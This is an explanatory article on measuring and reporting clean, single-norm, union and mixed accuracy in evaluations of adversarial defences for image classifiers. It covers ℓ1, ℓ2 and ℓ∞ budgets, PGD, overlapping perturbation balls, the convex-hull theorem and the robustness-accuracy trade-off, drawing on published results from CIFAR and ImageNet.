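# Clean, single-norm, union and mixed accuracy in tests of adversarial defences: how to measure, report and read them

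## What is being measured: classifiers, attacks and the four accuracies

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Its accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a test set, a collection of labelled pictures kept out of its training. Research on adversarial robustness studies how accuracy changes when somebody deliberately alters the pictures. A defence is any way of building or training a classifier so that it still labels altered pictures correctly. The usual evidence that a defence works is a table of accuracies under different attacks.

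### Adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the term to an earlier paper by Szegedy and colleagues. NIST's taxonomy classes the technique as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the trained classifier's input but not its training. A person looking at an altered image still sees the original object.

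*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) tests an extreme attack, which changes only one of the 1,024 pixels in each picture. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack starts with random candidates, each consisting of a pixel position and a new red, green and blue value. It combines candidates into new ones, compares them using the probabilities the network assigns to the labels, and replaces an old candidate whenever its successor does better. It needs only these probabilities, not the network's gradients or structure. On pictures from the original test set, the attack succeeded in 22.6% to 35.2% of cases, depending on which of three undefended networks it targeted.

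A testable definition of an adversarial example needs a measure of how large a change is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the image x if the distance between the two is at most some small number ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. This assumes that so small a change leaves the true class unchanged. Some definitions also require the classifier to get x right. This makes no difference to accuracy tables, because making no change is always within the limit, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as wrong under every attack.

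### Three norms, worked out on four pixels

Su and colleagues limited how many pixels the attacker could change and let those pixels take any colour. Most defence papers instead limit the size of the change, measured with one of three norms. For example, an attacker might change four pixels in a greyscale image, where values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by +0.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.1 and leave the rest alone.

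- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = √0.25 = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

Colour images work the same way, except that each pixel contributes three numbers, so a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them.

The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞. The four changes above, if applied to four colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, would be far inside the ℓ1 budget, exactly at the limit in ℓ2, and about thirteen times too large in ℓ∞. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ norm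 of 0.03, which the budget just allows, but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.66 and an ℓ1 norm of about 92, both well over budget. An ℓ1 budget allows strong changes to a few pixels, an ℓ∞ budget allows faint changes to all of them, and ℓ2 falls in between. With these budgets, none of the three sets of allowed perturbations contains another, so a test in one norm misses some perturbations that the others allow.

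Some older tables use a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of "8" in them equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale of 0 to 1.

### The threat model

Carlini and colleagues define a full threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goals and knowledge hardly vary in the tables discussed here. Any wrong label counts as a success, and the attacker has complete knowledge of the network and its defence (a white-box attack). NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The set of perturbations the attacker may use does change from column to column, and "threat model" has become shorthand for that set. For example, "ℓ∞ at 8/255" and "ℓ2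 at 0.5" are different threat models.

Stating the threat model makes a robustness claim falsifiable, but it also restricts what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, someone who fools the classifier with an ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.1 has found something useful but has not broken the defence, because the claim did not cover ℓ∞. This rule is fair to the people who build defences, but it means that a claim can stand unrefuted for years while the classifier fails against an attacker who uses a different norm.

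### Adversarial training and PGD

Most of the defences in these tables descend from adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the perturbation and S is the set of allowed perturbations. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation that gives the largest loss. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

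For the inner part Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, PGD. It builds on the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, all in one step. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

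The symbol α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for training on CIFAR-10, on the scale from 0 to 255, the attack on one picture runs like this:

1. Start from a random point at most 8 away from the original in every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
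3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that is now more than 8 from the original back to 8.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until seven rounds are complete.

The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture and repeats the procedure with the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, would justify this step if PGD found the worst perturbation exactly, because the gradient at that perturbation is the right gradient for the outer problem. PGD finds it only approximately, but Maini and colleagues note that the method gives good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

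The attack step is different for other norms. For ℓ2, the attack moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For ℓ1, the steepest step puts the entire change on the one input value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this so slow that they designed a variant that updates many values at once. Maini and colleagues combined the norms in one attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps whichever raises the loss most. MSD can also replace PGD in training.

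PGD searches for the inner maximum, which usually can't be computed exactly for a real network, and the search can miss it. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, accuracy was 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty, with the same budget. The same network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, while ordinary training of that architecture reached 95.2%. Later work has raised robust accuracy, but in 2025 NIST still listed lower accuracy on clean data as a usual effect of adversarial training.

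### The four datasets

Most results in this literature come from tests on four public datasets. The counts below for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026).

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 10,000 |
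| CIFAR-100 | colour photographs, finer categories | 32 × 32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs from the web | varies, commonly cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 50,000 (validation set) |

Strong attacks are slow, so many papers run them on only part of the test set. Tramèr and Boneh used 1,000 images, as did Maini and colleagues, so each image changes their accuracy figures by a tenth of a percentage point. Some recent work replaces ImageNet with ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes.

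### The four accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. It shows whether the model works at all, and a robustness figure means little without it. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks trained against a strong attack end up giving every image the same label. No perturbation can change such a network's output, but the network is useless. High clean accuracy, in turn, does not imply robustness. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model that scored 95.7% on clean images and 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255.

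Single-norm accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation within a fixed budget under one norm. Recent papers mostly measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and report one column per norm.

Union accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every listed threat model. It measures robustness to an attacker who can choose a different kind of perturbation for each image. An image labelled correctly under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks but mislabelled under the ℓ1 attack counts as an error, which is why Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, call union accuracy stricter than the single-norm accuracies.

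Mixed accuracy is accuracy under an attack, or on a stream of test images, that combines norms. It is used to test whether the model withstands an attacker who combines kinds of perturbation rather than choosing just one. In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the attacker uses a fraction β of one perturbation budget and 1 − β of another, and adds both perturbations to the same image. Other papers mix norms differently, so readers cannot interpret the figure unless the paper describes the mixing.

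### Why papers print them side by side

The early defences mostly targeted one norm, very often ℓ∞. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against ℓ∞ attacks only. They then tested the networks with ℓ2 attacks, and the MNIST network showed considerable resistance, but they left richer notions of image similarity to future research. When other researchers attacked such models in different norms, the robustness often failed to carry over, and training against one kind of perturbation sometimes made a model more vulnerable to another.

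Tramèr and Boneh built a toy problem that shows how this can happen. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each only weakly correlated with the label. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by enough to reverse all these correlations, but cannot flip the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but achieves almost nothing by spreading that budget over the weak features. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ1 attack, while one that relies on the weak features resists only the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this problem has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The theorem does not show that the conflict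 is inevitable for real photographs, which are much more complicated, but it does show that high ℓ∞ accuracy, by itself, is no evidence of robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh therefore reported clean accuracy, accuracy for each kind of perturbation, the union and the mean in a single row. Maini and colleagues used a similar layout in 2020, with a bottom row for all attacks together. Recent papers still do much the same. *S2O* (2026), which regularises a network's weights during adversarial training, gives clean, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and union accuracy for CIFAR-10, and Zhang and Wang report the same five measures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Tests in a single norm remain common, though. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found that ℓ∞ testing alone overstated their robustness.

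## Choosing the norms and budgets before measuring

Accuracy under attack means little without the attack's budget. Jiang and Singh, in *RAMP* (2024), trained four CIFAR-10 networks in the same way and attacked each with a different ℓ2 budget. The network attacked with a budget of 0.25 was 75.6% accurate, and the one attacked with a budget of 1.5 was 25.5% accurate. The choice of budgets therefore partly determines the results before any attack is run.

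### Budgets in use

Researchers have not agreed on one set of budgets, even for CIFAR. Jiang and Singh call 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1 the "standard values". Croce and Hein (2022) used the same three in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. But in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-l_p Attacks*, Wang, Li and Hero (2024) doubled the ℓ2 budget to 1 and called their set "commonly used". All budgets here are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

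| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | Jiang and Singh; *S2O* |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 | Maini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | Croce and Hein; Jiang and Singh; Zhang and Wang; *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 1 | 12 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | Jiang and Singh; *S2O* |
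| ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | Croce and Hein; Jiang and Singh |
| ImageNet-100 | 4/255 | 2 | 75 | Zhang and Wang |

Researchers choose some budgets partly for convenience. Croce and Hein set the ℓ2 budget for ImageNet at 2 because robust accuracy at that budget was still around 40%, high enough to compare models.

### How the three balls overlap

The set of all perturbations within a budget is a ball in the chosen norm. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and at its corners every value has changed by the full ε, as in the earlier example that shifted all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by 0.03. At ε = 8/255, a corner has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and an ℓ1 length of about 96, which puts it outside an ℓ1 ball of radius 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 uses 1 of the 12 units in the ℓ1 budget but is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget, so neither ball contains the other.

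Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, give the general condition. If an image has d values, no ball contains another as long as:

- ε1 lies between ε∞ and d × ε∞,
- ε2 lies between ε∞ and √d × ε∞, and
- ε1 lies between ε2 and √d × ε2.

They also checked how much the attacks overlap in practice. On ordinarily trained networks, at the budgets they used, no adversarial example from the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack fell inside the other norm's ball.

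One row of the table fails the second condition. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a corner of the cube has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so the cube fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. Any image that withstands every allowed ℓ2 perturbation also withstands every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation. The union accuracy at 2/255, 0.5 and 12 includes three norms, but the ℓ∞ test can't lower it.

### The convex-hull theorem

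Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly everywhere in the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 and everywhere in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The kind of classifier determines how much ℓ2 robustness follows.

For an arbitrary classifier, not much follows. Consider a perturbation that changes one value by 9/255 and each of the other 3,071 values by 1/255. It breaks the ℓ∞ budget because of the one large change, and it just breaks the ℓ1 budget, with a sum of about 12.08. Its ℓ2 length is only 0.22. Croce and Hein proved that the shortest perturbation outside both balls has this ℓ2 length:

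√( ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

For CIFAR this comes to about 0.218. The two guarantees together cover less than half of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

An affine classifier does much better. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the images that it assigns to one class form a convex region: if it labels two images correctly, it also labels every image on the straight line between them correctly. Its guarantee therefore extends from the two balls to their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein calculated how far the hull reaches. For d ≥ 2 and ε1 between ε∞ and d × ε∞, the smallest ℓp length outside the hull is

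ε1 / ( ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q)

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ2, both p and q equal 2. With the usual CIFAR budgets the calculation runs as follows:

1. ε1/ε∞ = 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so α = 0.5.
2. 382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 382.25, and its square root is 19.55.
3. 12 / 19.55 = 0.614.

Croce and Hein report 0.6178 in their 2022 paper, but the formula gives 0.614. The square root of ε1 × ε∞ is a good shortcut because it gives the same value to three decimals. This radius does not depend on the number of pixels, unlike the radius for an arbitrary classifier.

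To see where the number comes from, suppose a classifier's score is the sum of k of the pixel values. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the score by at most 12, whatever k is. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by k × 8/255, and an ℓ2 attacker with budget r by r × √k. The ℓ2 attacker is strongest relative to the better of the other two when those are equally strong, at about k = 382. There the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers can each shift the score by about 12, while an ℓ2 attacker can shift it by 9.8 with a budget of 0.5 and by 19.5 with a budget of 1. If the label changed only after a shift of 15, the classifier would pass the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ tests but fail the ℓ2 test with a budget of 1.

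For an affine classifier, therefore, an ℓ2 test at 0.5 adds nothing once the image has passed the other two tests, while tests at 1 and 1.5 do add something. An image passes here only if no perturbation in the ball changes its label; an attack's failure to find one is not enough. The theorem also allows pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. Real attacks stay within that range, which can create exceptions for pixels that are already close to black or white.

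The same formula gives 0.60 for the budgets of Maini and colleagues, so their ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is also inside the hull. For an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, it gives 0.31, so the ℓ2 test at 0.5 is a separate requirement. For ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 255 give almost exactly 2, the ℓ2 budget that Croce and Hein used. Zhang and Wang kept that ℓ2 budget for ImageNet-100 but reduced the ℓ1 budget to 75, which reduces the radius to 1.08.

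### How far this carries over to neural networks

Most image classifiers are not affine, but networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, are piecewise affine. They divide the space of images into many regions and behave like a different affine classifier in each. Croce and Hein proved a version of the theorem for these networks that replaces the two budgets with the image's ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances to the nearest border, which may be the border of its region or of its class within that region. If a region border is close, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is small. Croce and Hein therefore added a term to the training loss that pushes the borders away from the training images, but in 2022 they wrote that this worked only for small networks and relatively small budgets.

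Wang and colleagues restate the original theorem for piecewise affine classifiers without this condition. Their version is false, because a piecewise affine network can be correct throughout both balls and still change its answer at the perturbation of length 0.22 described above.

Croce and Hein tested whether trained networks behave as if the theorem held. They trained copies of one ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three more epochs (passes through the training set), each with a different pair of budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. Every pair had the same hull radius, about 0.61, but the radius for an arbitrary classifier varied from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks had similar ℓ2 accuracy at all ℓ2 budgets, as expected from the hull. This is fairly good evidence that the hull is the better guide, though it comes from one small network and one dataset. Some of the similarity may also come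 from the shared starting weights, which already gave 59.8% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at 0.5.

Training results are consistent with this. Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein based on the theorem, uses ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks but not ℓ2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's MAX method runs all three attacks on each image and trains on the most damaging one. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the two methods reached almost the same ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10, 66.4% for E-AT and 66.0% for MAX. With a budget of 1.5, far outside the hull, Jiang and Singh measured 25.5% for E-AT and 35.7% for MAX.

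An ℓ2 test at 0.5 is unlikely to change union accuracy much for a network adversarially trained against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. It is still worth running, because no theorem rules out a failure and other kinds of defence may behave differently.

### Which norm determines the union

An image counts towards union accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy. Raising the budget in one norm lowers accuracy in that norm, which eventually becomes the lowest and limits the union. The four Jiang and Singh networks from the start of this section show this change. Jiang and Singh trained them with E-AT at fixed ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, so the ℓ2 budget affected only the test.

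| ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ accuracy (8/255) | ℓ2 accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.3% | 75.6% | 52.9% | 40.5% |
| 0.75 | 41.2% | 57.6% | 53.0% | 40.5% |
| 1.0 | 41.0% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 40.3% |
| 1.5 | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |

As the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.25 to 1.0, ℓ2 accuracy fell by 28 points but union accuracy fell by only 0.2, because nearly all the images lost to the ℓ2 attack had already failed another test. At 1.5, the ℓ2 attack was the strongest of the three, and union accuracy equalled ℓ2 accuracy. This change came well above the hull radius of 0.61, where an affine classifier's guarantee ends. A test beyond that radius may or may not find new failures.

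The ℓ∞ budget had a similar effect, although here the training budgets changed too. At 2/255, E-AT's union accuracy was 55.4%, the same as its ℓ1 accuracy. At 16/255 it was 18.7%, close to its ℓ∞ accuracy of 18.8%. The ℓ1 budget had less effect on union accuracy. When it rose from 6 to 18, with the ℓ∞ budget fixed at 8/255, ℓ1 accuracy fell from 63.9% to 44.3%, but union accuracy fell only from 42.8% to 38.0%. This was because ℓ∞ accuracy was the lowest of the three single-norm accuracies throughout.

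*S2O* reports one method at two sets of budgets. With budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, the method's union accuracy was 59.9%, equal to its ℓ1 accuracy. With budgets of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, its union accuracy was 37.5%, and its lowest single-norm accuracy was 37.6%, for ℓ2. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know that the method's weakest norm changed with the budgets.

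The choice of budgets also affects the gap between defences. MAX beat E-AT in union accuracy by one point at the first of these settings (56.4% to 55.4%) and by ten at the second (35.6% to 25.5%). Jiang and Singh explain that E-AT does worse at the second setting because it does not train on ℓ2 examples. The larger ℓ2 budget is a legitimate test, but it favours any method that trains on ℓ2 attacks over one designed for a smaller budget.

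Which norm is hardest also depends on the budgets. Croce and Hein found ℓ∞ the hardest threat model on CIFAR-10 and ℓ1 the hardest on ImageNet. Their ℓ1 budget on ImageNet was 255, more than three times the 75 that Zhang and Wang allowed on ImageNet-100.

### Why unions at different budgets are not comparable

Union accuracies at different budgets measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, but the CIFAR rows in the table of budgets are in order of difficulty. From the first row to the fifth, the ℓ1 budget stays at 12 and the other two never shrink, so each row allows every perturbation that the row above allows. A given network's true union accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same from one row to the next. If a network scores 45% at 8/255, 1 and 12, its true score at 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on the same images can't be lower, unless the attacks in the harder test missed some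 adversarial examples. But a network that scores 45% in the easier setting could have almost any lower score in the harder one.

Single-norm accuracies are also hard to compare when the budgets differ. Wang and colleagues report an ℓ2 accuracy of 46.5% for E-AT at a budget of 1, while Croce and Hein report 66.4% at a budget of 0.5. The networks differ too, but most of the gap probably comes from the budgets, because Jiang and Singh got 47.3% at a budget of 1 with the same architecture that Croce and Hein used.

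Even the gap between ℓ∞ budgets of 0.03 and 8/255 may matter. In Jiang and Singh's E-AT results, ℓ∞ accuracy fell by roughly 4 points for each extra 1/255 between 4/255 and 12/255. At that rate, moving from 0.03 to 8/255 would lower accuracy by a little over one point, which is more than the 0.6 points by which their own method beat MAX at the standard budgets.

### A procedure for choosing and stating budgets

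1. Write down what the defence is meant to withstand, and choose norms and budgets that leave the true class of the image unchanged.
2. Include an established set without alterations if the results are to stand beside published ones. The obvious choices are 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR, and 4/255, 2 and 255 for ImageNet. Report any other set in addition to it.
3. Check the three conditions for overlapping balls. If one ball lies inside another, say so, because its column can't affect the union.
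4. Compute √(ε1 × ε∞) and compare it with the ℓ2 budget. If the ℓ2 budget is larger, treat ℓ2 as a separate requirement and consider training against it.
5. Measure one reference network per norm, trained and tested in that norm. Jiang and Singh use the two lowest scores to identify the norms that conflict most. At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, the networks of Croce and Hein scored 48.1% in ℓ∞, 59.5% in ℓ1 and 68.7% in ℓ2, so ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are the pair to watch.
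6. Fix the budgets before testing the new defence, and report every set tested. Curves over a range of budgets can supplement the table.

The statement needs to include each attack's norm and budget, the pixel scale and the image size after cropping. It should also specify whether the budget applies before or after any rescaling of the inputs, and give the training budgets if they differ from the test budgets. For CIFAR-10, one line is enough: "ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12, on 32 × 32 colour images with values from 0 to 1, in training and testing."

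The scale is especially easy to misread for ImageNet, where an ℓ1 budget of 255 looks like a pixel value but is the total change summed over the image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Some published papers also report budgets incorrectly or inconsistently. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* gives "ε2 = 2" as the ImageNet budget for both its ℓ∞ and its ℓ1 attack. On a scale of 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 2 would let the attacker replace any picture with any other, so the experiment can't have used it, and readers can't compare the resulting union accuracy of 20.17% with other results. In the appendix to *RAMP*, the text lists ℓ1 budgets up to 15, while the table captions go up to 18.

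## Reporting clean accuracy

Clean accuracy needs its own column because it is the upper limit for every other accuracy in the table. Images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also count as errors under every attack, so a classifier with 80% clean accuracy can't have a robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack) above 80%.

The limit holds only if the test counts errors this way. A script that attacks every image and records only the final answer may accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) prevents this by giving each image its worst result across four attacks and the unaltered version. Both figures must also come from the same network and the same images. This is easy to forget when the attacks run on 1,000 images and the clean test runs on all 10,000.

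A robust accuracy above the clean accuracy indicates a mistake. For example, an appendix to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) lists a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s with a test accuracy of 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% under attack. At least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Useless defences

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a classifier as robust at an image if it gives the same label to every allowed perturbation of that image, even if that label is wrong. By this definition, the small networks of Mądry and colleagues that gave every image the same label were perfectly robust. Clean accuracy shows that such a network has learned nothing. If it calls every CIFAR-10 picture a frog, it scores 10% both on clean images and under every attack, because a tenth of the test images are frogs.

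The opposite failure, high clean accuracy without robustness, is normal for undefended networks but can also occur after adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four fast adversarial training methods, all based on one-step attacks, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The simplest method had the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, but scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. The method with the lowest clean accuracy, 74.73%, scored 41.65% under the same attack.

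### What a defence costs in ordinary use

Most images that a deployed classifier receives come from people who are not attacking it, and for them clean accuracy is the only figure that matters. But a clean accuracy of 84% doesn't show how much the defence lowers accuracy unless the reader knows what an undefended network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

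| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best undefended model | Mean gap to best | Mean gap to same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 99.50% | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 99.50% | 7.71 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 96.08% | 29.47 points | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 91.00% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

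The gap to the best undefended model is the clean accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust one. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ defence misclassifies about 25 times as many ordinary images as the best undefended model (12.5% against 0.5%). Part of that gap comes from older or smaller architectures, so the last column gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence itself. That estimate is still rough because about half of the matches use a related architecture whose undefended accuracy was available. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points.

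Researchers can avoid the matching problem by training the same architecture on the same data without the defence and reporting its clean accuracy in the first row of the table.

### Errors and losses

A classifier with a robust accuracy of 45% fails on 55% of images under attack. It misclassified some of these images before any attack, and classified the rest correctly until the attacker changed them. If C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy, both in per cent, the first group is 100 − C per cent of all images and the second is C − R per cent. Bunzel notes that Zhang and colleagues split robust error in a similar way in 2019.

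The split for the most robust model on each ℓ∞ leaderboard in *VanillaBench* looks like this:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Wrong before the attack | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 6.40% | 18.32% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 24.87% | 30.35% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 21.20% | 16.68% |

The attack causes about three quarters of the failures on CIFAR-10 but fewer than half on ImageNet, where even complete resistance to the attack would raise robust accuracy only to 78.80%. Someone trying to improve the ImageNet model therefore has at least as much reason to work on clean accuracy as on robustness.

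*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) also treats accuracy under perturbation as the result of both clean accuracy and robustness, but reports that a model with low robustness can do worse under perturbation as its clean accuracy rises. This can happen when a perturbation is allowed to correct a mistake, but not when the results table counts clean errors as errors under every attack.

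### Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy

The ratio R/C is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. It can rank a worse model first, even though it seems to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested the following two networks, among others, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) | Ratio |
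|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | 80.18% | 50.00% | 62.4% |
| Generalist-D, clean and ℓ∞ | 91.03% | 52.91% | 58.1% |

Generalist-D is better than RMC by 10.85 points on clean images and by 2.91 points under attack, yet RMC has the higher ratio. Generalist-D's gain under attack is 27% of its gain on clean images. This is well below RMC's ratio of 62%, so the extra images pull Generalist-D's ratio down. A network can raise its ratio by misclassifying fragile images before any attack, and the network that labels every image a frog has a ratio of 100%.

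### A model of the trade-off

Defences usually lower clean accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues built a simple data model in which this is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

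With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the numbers work out as follows:

1. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time.
2. One weak feature alone is right about 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.
3. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, because the noise largely cancels. Its sign is right 99.9% of the time.
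4. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average now has mean −0.03y, and its sign is right 0.1% of the time.
5. The same budget can't change the sign of the strong feature, which stays at 95%.

A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will use the weak features, since they raise that accuracy from 95% to nearly 100%. These features fail under attack because each carries so little information that a tiny shift reverses it, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift them all at once. Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, described earlier, uses similar features to make robustness under one norm conflict with robustness under another.

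This trade-off applies to every classifier, however it combines the features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most δ × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This happens because the attacker can make one class look like the other. After the attack, an input with label +1 typically has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. An unattacked input with label −1 looks exactly the same in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same answer. If it relies on the weak features, it correctly classifies the 5% of clean inputs with a misleading strong feature but misclassifies the 95% of attacked inputs with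 a correct one, hence the factor of 19 (95/5).

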